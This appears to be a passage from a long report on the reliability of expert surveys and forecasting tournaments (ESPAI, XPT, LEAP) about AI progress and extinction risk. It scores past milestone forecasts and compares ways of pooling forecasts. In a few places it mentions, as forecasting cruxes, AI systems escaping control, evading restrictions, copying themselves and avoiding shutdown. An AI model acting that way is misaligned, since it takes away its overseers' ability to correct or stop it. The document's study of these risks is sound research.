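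How much to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, show that it is best not to extremize at all if everyone has the same evidence, and to extremize a lot if their evidence is independent. In their analysis, the aggregate should move away from the prior, which is the estimate a person would make before seeing any of the experts' evidence and need not be 50%. For a broad class of situations, they recommend multiplying the distance between the average and the prior by a factor that approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows.

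The ESPAI doesn't supply a prior for human extinction, and without one we can't tell whether extremizing should raise or lower the average. If the prior is 1%, an average of 5% becomes about 8%. If the prior is 10%, the same average becomes about 1.3%. Extremizing also requires an estimate of how much the respondents' evidence overlaps, which the survey doesn't measure. An organiser could instead find the best extremizing factor from many resolved questions, but a factor that suited forecasts about computer games and song-writing might not suit forecasts of extinction.

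### Weighting by track record

Another correction gives more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate. This requires a record of each person's forecasts on resolved questions, which the ESPAI didn't collect when it recruited respondents. Each respondent's forecasts on four narrower tasks could provide a limited record, but four forecasts are too few to separate skill from luck.

A longer record might not be enough either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that forecasting platforms do well on precise, short-term questions, but that it is unclear whether they would do as well on distant, loosely defined events. Someone good at predicting next year's test scores may be no better than others at predicting whether governments could contain a hostile AI system.

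Organisers who don't have respondents' track records could judge respondents by the reasons they give. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, scores for the quality of individual forecasts' written explanations correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.15 to 0.17). Such scores may be useful across thousands of forecasts, but they are a weak basis for deciding which AI researchers to trust.

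### Answers that are more popular than expected

The "surprisingly popular" method tries to identify knowledgeable people without relying on track records. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, and expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore received more votes than people had predicted on average. The method selects the answer that is more popular than predicted, which here is the correct one.

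Across 490 questions about subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The art prices show how it can help with the shared-information problem. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so a typical professional has a 30% chance of recognising that an unfamiliar $100,000 painting is worth more than $30,000. A majority vote of the professional panel is right only 10% of the time, because each voter has counted the same general knowledge. The method corrects for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% of the panel votes for it.

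The gains are smaller when the question is about the future. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) compared the method with majority voting on sports results and the 2018 American elections. They used a quiz to identify knowledgeable people, except in the basketball study. Nearly all the participants in that study were recruited from fan and betting forums or a sport psychology course, and the whole sample was well informed. The table shows the share of predictions that were correct, and includes the statistical forecasting website FiveThirtyEight for comparison.

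| Event and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, high quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, high quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, everyone | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Among people who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method did worse than majority voting (71.8% against 77.3%). *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) developed a version for probabilities, which would suit the ESPAI better than a method for choosing between answers. With extremizing added, this version outperformed existing approaches on 500 yes-or-no problems.

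Both methods require respondents to predict what others will answer. The ESPAI has asked some respondents how much they disagree with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, but an answer such as "a moderate amount" can't replace a numerical prediction. The organisers could easily add a question such as "What do you think the average answer will be?", and it would be worth asking a random subset of respondents.

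Even then, the method might favor an answer because respondents misjudge their colleagues' opinions, rather than because its supporters know more about AI. The people who knew about Harrisburg also knew that others didn't. But if AI researchers underestimate how many of their colleagues worry about extinction, worry will be surprisingly popular whether or not the worried researchers have better evidence. Prelec and colleagues also warn that if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

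### Why pooling cannot remove a shared bias

Better pooling can fix errors that come from how organisers combine the answers. A median limits the effect of careless outliers, and a more flexible curve represents each person's forecast more accurately. With the right extra data, organisers can also correct an overcautious pooled forecast by extremizing it (moving it closer to 0% or 100%), and can use people's predictions of each other's answers to give less weight to information everyone already has.

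None of these methods removes a shared bias. Suppose the question's format led each of the five researchers at the start of this section to give odds ten times higher than they believed. Without that distortion, the median would have been 0.5% instead of 5%, the mean 2.2% instead of 13.2%, and the geometric mean of odds about 0.4% instead of 3.5%. All three results are far too high, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. Extremizing away from 50% would lower the figures, which might help by luck, but it would make the error worse if the format had led people to answer too low.

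A more sophisticated formula can't remove a bias the researchers share, because a pooling rule uses only their answers, and five unbiased researchers could have given the same ones. Correcting a shared bias reliably requires other evidence, such as how similar forecasts turned out.

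## How the survey forecasts have fared so far

Comparing forecasts with events is the most direct way to find an error that respondents share. This isn't possible yet for HLMI or extinction, but AI systems can now do some of the ESPAI's narrower tasks. Even those forecasts are hard to score, because people disagree about whether a machine has really done the tasks.

### The 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) scored the first survey's forecasts for 32 tasks, using the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format. The survey defined a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could carry it out in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe what a laboratory could do, so Levermore checked what laboratories had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because a feasible task could still take up to a year to carry out, he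 compared those achievements with the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

On this test, AI had mastered ten of the tasks (90% confidence range: 7 to 15), while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50% to everything and 0.33 for someone who picks percentages at random.

Levermore rounded most of the probabilities down. If the median respondent gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted the forecast as 10%. He thought this was unfair to the experts, but drawing straight lines between the stated points gives a score of 0.22, so the rounding made little difference.

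Answering 50% to everything is an easy baseline to beat when AI has mastered fewer than a third of the tasks. A forecaster who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace, which was an achievement in 2016, but they had only a limited idea of which tasks would come first. With the straight-line method, their forecasts averaged 37% for the tasks AI has mastered and 25% for the rest.

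The forecasts were not generally too early or too late. Levermore calculated that the score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every milestone had been forecast to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if the forecast waits had been shorter by the same factor. But there were large errors on individual tasks, in both directions:

| Error | Tasks |
|---|---|
| AI mastered the task, though the forecast was below 25% | Transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, making a video of a scene from a new angle, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining its moves in games |
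| AI had not publicly mastered the task, though the forecast was at least 50% | Winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry |

Progress was faster than expected in language and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

### How much depends on a few judgements

Readers of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum version of the analysis, challenged several of these verdicts. For the Python task, the system was supposed to receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models' training data already included sorting programs. Levermore took the restriction to cover only what the system receives when asked to do the task, and counted the task as a success.

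He changed his mind about two other tasks. One reader pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of StarCraft players but not the champions, so he reclassified that task as unmet. The same reader persuaded him that ChatGPT could explain moves in games. These changes moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. If he had also accepted that GPT-4 could write a good high-school essay, the score would have been 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything.

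The score also depended on the cut-off date. ChatGPT came out less than three months before Levermore's cut-off, and at least three of the ten successes probably depended on chatbots of that kind. If those three had been achieved slightly later, the score would have been about 0.14, because the researchers had given all three tasks a low probability. Tasks that depend on the same advance are weaker evidence than unrelated events.

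Some forecasts may appear to have failed only because laboratories put little effort into the tasks. The median respondent in 2016 gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best people at Angry Birds within six years, but laboratories had little reason to work on the game. Levermore guessed that if the leading laboratories had spent a year on four unmet tasks, including Angry Birds and laundry, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of them.

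The same discussion raised a more serious complaint about the 2022 survey, whose respondents still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months and at least one that AI had already reached. Levermore agreed that they seemed "pretty poorly clued up on recent developments". Grace and colleagues also report that the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 survey for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared. Part of the explanation may be that asking how many *years until* a task is feasible discourages people from answering zero. But if many respondents didn't know what machines could already do outside their own specialities, their forecasts had a poor starting point.

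### The 2023 forecasts after three years

The table compares eight forecasts from the 2023 survey with events up to early December 2026. Where Grace and colleagues report a wait in years, the date is 2023 plus that wait. The other dates are upper limits based on the order of tasks in their chart. For example, the chart places the Angry Birds and StarCraft tasks before fine-tuning a language model, which respondents expected by 2028.

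| Task | 50% chance by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments, from a specification | 2028 at the latest | Achieved |
| Download an open-source language model and improve it by further training | 2028 at the latest | Achieved |
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2028 at the latest | No clear public success |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players in half of games, from video of the screen | 2028 at the latest | No clear public success |
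| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2033 at the latest | Achieved |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | 2033 at the latest | No clear public success |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | No clear public success |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Achieved, with some dispute |

The evidence for the two software tasks is indirect but strong. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Building one payment site or fine-tuning one model is well within that range.

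The evidence on the Putnam competition is more direct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek, reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human entrant scored 90. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching the best human entrants within 35 years.

Angry Birds and StarCraft are the clearest examples of tasks that respondents expected AI to master early and that it apparently still hasn't. Angry Birds had the third-earliest forecast date of the 39 tasks, shortly after simple Python programs and school essays. These forecasts are not yet wrong, since 2028 hasn't arrived. The lack of a public success is also weak evidence about whether AI can do these tasks, for the same reason as in 2016.

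### A long-unsolved mathematics problem

Respondents expected the last task in the table to take longest. AI would receive a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and would have to "solve one without more input from humans". The 50% date was 2050, three years after the date for HLMI. Work on three problems in late 2026, with different amounts of human input, is relevant to this forecast.

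According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI published a solution that month to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the method came from outside OpenAI's system, and the result may not satisfy the survey's wording.

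Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof in November, for a fluid with no outside force. Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). The proof was heavily AI-assisted, but it doesn't count either, because people and machines produced it together.

Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The result is a poor match for the survey's question because, although Claude did a great deal of the mathematics, the work began with a human expert's guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann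 Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The best match for this milestone is the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, ignoring two trivial cases. In December Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample, signed by Claude. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and that a formal version passed a computer check. Checking a finished proof doesn't count as input to finding it, so unless the researchers' instructions included mathematical hints, AI reached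 this milestone about 24 years before the forecast date.

The estimate of 2050 does not look like a good one under any plausible view of how much people helped in 2026, which is the remaining point of disagreement. A stricter judge might still wait for a fuller account of how the researchers used the model.

The 2023 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. Respondents expected the mathematics problem to be solved later than HLMI, so they probably gave it a chance of about 10% or less by the end of 2026. The forecast therefore allowed for an early success, and one such surprise would prove little on its own, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

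Other groups of forecasters were also surprised. The 17 people who answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035, though their question was somewhat more demanding because it also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median member of a panel of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Riemann proof easily meets that looser condition.

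Both groups expected success earlier than the ESPAI respondents did, as they should have after another year or two of progress, but their forecasts were still cautious. The three groups were largely different people answering differently worded questions, so their caution probably came more from the evidence available to everyone than from the ESPAI's wording or choice of respondents.

### Whether the errors lean one way

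In the 2023 results, all the clear errors in the table are milestones that arrived before their forecast dates. But three years after a survey, those are almost the only errors anyone can see, because nobody can tell that a task forecast for 2040 is late until 2040 has passed. The results are therefore only weak evidence that AI researchers always underestimate progress, which would be a reason to move the HLMI forecast earlier.

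A fairer test counts all the tasks that should have become feasible by a given date. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Straight-line interpolation implies that about 18 should have become feasible by then. Levermore counted ten in 2023. Essays, the Putnam competition and everyday translation between major languages bring the total to 13, so five of the remaining 19 tasks would have to qualify to reach 18. That seems quite possible, since the remaining tasks include reading text aloud, recognising an object after seeing it once and proving publishable theorems. A careful rescoring might again find that the overall pace was about right.

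The errors do lean one way within particular subjects. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within 35 years, and of producing and proving theorems worthy of top journals within 50. In 2023 a different and much larger group of respondents expected publishable theorems in 2045 and the solution of a famous unsolved problem in 2050. Grace and colleagues observed that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could do either. Respondents to two surveys seven years apart thus expected progress in mathematics too late, which is good evidence of a shared bias that a larger sample would not have removed. On physical tasks and some games, respondents seem, if anything, to have expected progress too early.

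This pattern gives no simple correction for the HLMI forecasts, because the date of HLMI depends on the last task machines master. If that task is physical, respondents could have been decades wrong about mathematics and still be right about HLMI. But if AI systems that are good at mathematics and programming speed up robotics research, machines could also master the slowest tasks sooner than respondents expected.

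Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of people with much earlier timelines, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts of one year's results on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of them also gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. The accuracy of their test forecasts shows that they understood the technology's recent direction, but it doesn't confirm their views on catastrophe, just as the ESPAI's record on Python programs doesn't confirm its 5% figure.

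### From milestones to catastrophe

None of the milestones scored so far involves a company ignoring a warning, a government reacting too late or a system escaping control. A researcher could forecast all 39 tasks perfectly without knowing how likely such events are. Levermore adds that he found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. The XPT is better suited to investigating this because it asked the same people short-range and long-range questions.

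Respondents underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but they did not necessarily underestimate the danger. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI systems safe, which is a reason to raise the estimate of danger. However, the five-outcome question asks about the results of HLMI whenever it arrives, and respondents' median answer stayed at 5% when their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

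The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a probability estimate needs a sound basis, and that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have none.

Forecasters could base their estimates on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but no species has ever built machines more capable than itself. Forecasters can choose looser comparisons, such as the extinction of other species or the history of dangerous technologies, but these give very different answers and nobody can show which is right.

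A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, even if nothing like it has hit before, because they understand its orbit. No comparable theory lets researchers use an AI system's design to calculate the probability that it ends humanity.

People can reasonably trust a forecaster's personal judgement when the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. Nobody can build such a record on extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, the result will barely help distinguish one small probability from another. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk this century at 5% and another at 0.5%. The chance of survival would be 95% if the first were right and 99.5% if the second were, so a century without extinction would favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.05.

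This argument shows that nobody has validated the 5%, and that nobody can do so by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens, so the figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement. But it doesn't show that the risk is small, since an estimate of 0.01% has no better basis. Researchers can still run partial tests by scoring forecasts of things they can observe, such as how often AI systems evade restrictions and how quickly people notice. Those scores wouldn't validate an extinction probability, but they could show that some of the assumptions behind it are wrong.

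In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if it never writes down a probability. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks policy could avoid guesswork by ignoring the surveys. A government that does nothing about AI risk because the probabilities are unreliable is still treating the risk as too low to justify action.

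Grace's reply does not establish that the survey's guess is good. Nobody has shown that a crowd guesses better than an official about extinction, and the mathematics forecasts show that a well-informed crowd can be wrong by decades. Grace also concedes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", so the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is mostly about what to do with an unreliable number.

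A decision doesn't always require a precise probability. If a safety rule is justified at any risk above 0.1%, an estimate of 5% could be ten times too high without changing a government's decision to adopt the rule. But if the rule is justified only above 3%, the same error would reverse the decision, and the surveys' record so far can't rule out an error that large.

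## Comparison with forecasting tournaments and panels

ESPAI respondents spend about 15 minutes on the questionnaire and receive $50 whatever they answer. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which recruited skilled forecasters alongside specialists, gave everyone months to argue, and paid for accuracy. Since 2025 it has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. These projects correct several of ESPAI's weaknesses, but neither has produced an estimate of catastrophic risk that well-informed people agree on.

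### How the XPT worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The institute's full report lists 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters, though some published summaries reverse these two numbers. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, which kept their initial answers independent. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and gave their last forecasts.

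The institute could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so it rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030 and explanations that helped other people forecast better. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants give their own forecast and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say. The participants who predict the others' forecasts most accurately earn the most.

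Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard about a distant question, but it rewards them for predicting their colleagues' opinions rather than for being right. Superforecasters in the top fifth by reciprocal score gave a median estimate of 0.088% for the probability of extinction from AI, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This isn't a strong reason to prefer the lower figure, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone whose view is close to the typical one will therefore predict the typical answer well, even if it is wrong. Superforecasters outscored the experts mainly because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other.

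### The gap between experts and superforecasters

The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. This definition is narrower than the ESPAI's extinction questions, which also cover permanent disempowerment.

The groups were closer, in relative terms, on less extreme outcomes. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause and superforecasters gave 1%, a sixfold difference. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%, about a twofold difference.

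In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the two groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, for example on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Shared records seem to have produced agreement, and without them people had to rely on their general outlook.

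The two groups probably had different outlooks before the tournament began. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk. The experts therefore knew the arguments better, but many had chosen their work because they found those arguments convincing.

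Other skilled forecasters gave different answers again, so being good at forecasting evidently doesn't lead people to one view of these risks. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at about 30%, while XPT superforecasters answered 9% on a very similar question. Over the following year, the Metaculus estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. In May 2023, the institute asked a few XPT forecasters whether they wanted to change their answers, and most didn't.

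### Why months of debate changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments. They write that this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing faint clues about the future. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

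Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern can be explained without bias, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human ability should expect the near future to be fairly ordinary. The same people also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term, which suggests some bias.

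Some participants blamed the tournament. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk seriously and noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise among the people he dealt with. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions and should have given most of the time to a few central disagreements. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants complained of low effort and careless answers. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

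The lack of convergence is partly good for crowd wisdom. Unlike the students in the Zurich experiment, XPT participants didn't drift towards each other's answers, even though the background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. But exchanging views can improve a forecast only if people learn from each other, and there is little sign that participants did so on AI extinction.

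### How accurate the XPT forecasts have been

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The Forecasting Research Institute apparently counts a question with several dates as several questions, which would explain why McCluskey remembered 59.) According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

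On AI, however, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
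| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. If the four results were independent, these factors would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But improvements in language models explain all four, so the combined evidence is probably closer in strength to a single result than to 65 to 1. That is enough to conclude that the experts understood AI's direction somewhat better.

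Experts on climate technology also expected rapid change, but progress was slower than they predicted. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They also forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true amount was 0.01 million. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This helps to explain how the groups could be equally accurate overall.

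The tournament also offers a rare direct test of crowd wisdom on such questions. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, a large gain. However, individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

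The one clear miss in Epoch AI's survey about AI progress in 2025 was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI found that one common mistake among the few dozen people who explained their answers was to call the test hard without extending the existing trend in scores.

A forecaster can't use these formulas to estimate the risk of human extinction. There are no past cases to extrapolate from, and a formula that predicts no change would put the risk at zero and appear correct every year until humanity died out.

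### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to trust

The institute hoped that scores on early questions would show whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. So far they haven't. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Two explanations fit this result, and the data can't show which is right. Thirty-eight questions, only some of them about AI, may be too few to distinguish skilled participants from lucky ones, in which case a relationship could appear once more questions resolve. Alternatively, skill at short-range questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

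The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this does not show that they also underestimated the danger. The tournament's follow-up survey provides a partial check. Participants gave estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who took part raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. The experts, of whom only about 20 answered, raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI by 2070 therefore raised the superforecasters' median more than fourfold but still left it at a sixth of the experts' figure. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, and none of the questions scored so far tests that.

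The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If he does, that would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but it would provide little evidence about whether AGI leads to extinction.

A good record on elections and prices doesn't validate an AI model's extinction estimate any more than it validates a person's. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard the institute launched in September 2026, on which a group of AI models forecasts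 catastrophic risks. Machines can update such forecasts far more often than a human panel can, and at much lower cost.

### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes another attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute, in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only AI risk as the topic. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, holding video calls and looking for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

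The forecasts covered "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps humanity tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years. At the start, the median concerned participant gave AI a 25% chance of causing this by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The discussions don't account for all of this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

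These numbers don't represent experts or superforecasters in general, because the institute chose people who disagreed. The project was useful for testing explanations of the disagreement. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the cause. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%.

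When the organisers asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being. Many sceptics evidently thought the danger was real but distant. This question covered more outcomes than extinction, as well as a longer period, so the figures don't show that the groups agreed about extinction itself.

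Waiting until 2030 probably won't settle the matter either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points. That is an average over both possible answers, and one answer would matter much more than the other. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

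The two groups' cruxes rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. People who share an assumption will make correlated errors if it is wrong, however carefully they reason from it. Both groups also named a future change of mind among their peers as a highly informative crux. This may be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something, but it also makes opinions within each group likely to move together.

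### LEAP as a standing panel

LEAP is more like a regular opinion survey than the XPT was, but the institute can score the panel's forecasts. It surveys 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute sends out new questions roughly every month and asks for written reasons as well as numbers.

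The mixture of professions addresses a weakness of the ESPAI, whose respondents have all published AI research, but it has made little difference to the answers. When the institute compared the professions across the first three waves of questions, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The professions may agree because their separate knowledge points to the same answers or because they follow the same news. The groups are also small enough that the comparisons could miss modest differences.

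*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports uncertainty that a median alone would not show. It attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to the ranges that individuals gave around their own best guesses.

### A prediction reported as a probability

LEAP's questions have also had wording problems. In the first wave, in 2025, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer independently. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

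*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey had actually asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The blogger titotal described the problem in more detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. On average, that expert expects 23% of the votes to go to "rapid". Suppose another is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid anyway. Both could answer 23%, although only the first thinks a transformed world is possible by 2030. The first expert could also reasonably answer 0%, since that is the most likely share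 of the vote.

The institute asked respondents to predict how panelists would vote in 2030 because nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count votes and reward the people who predicted them. Its report mistakenly described the answers as the probability of the scenario. In November 2025 the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but we still don't know how respondents understood the question. Titotal thinks many probably misread it, since it was long and complicated, and some may have simply given the probability of each scenario.

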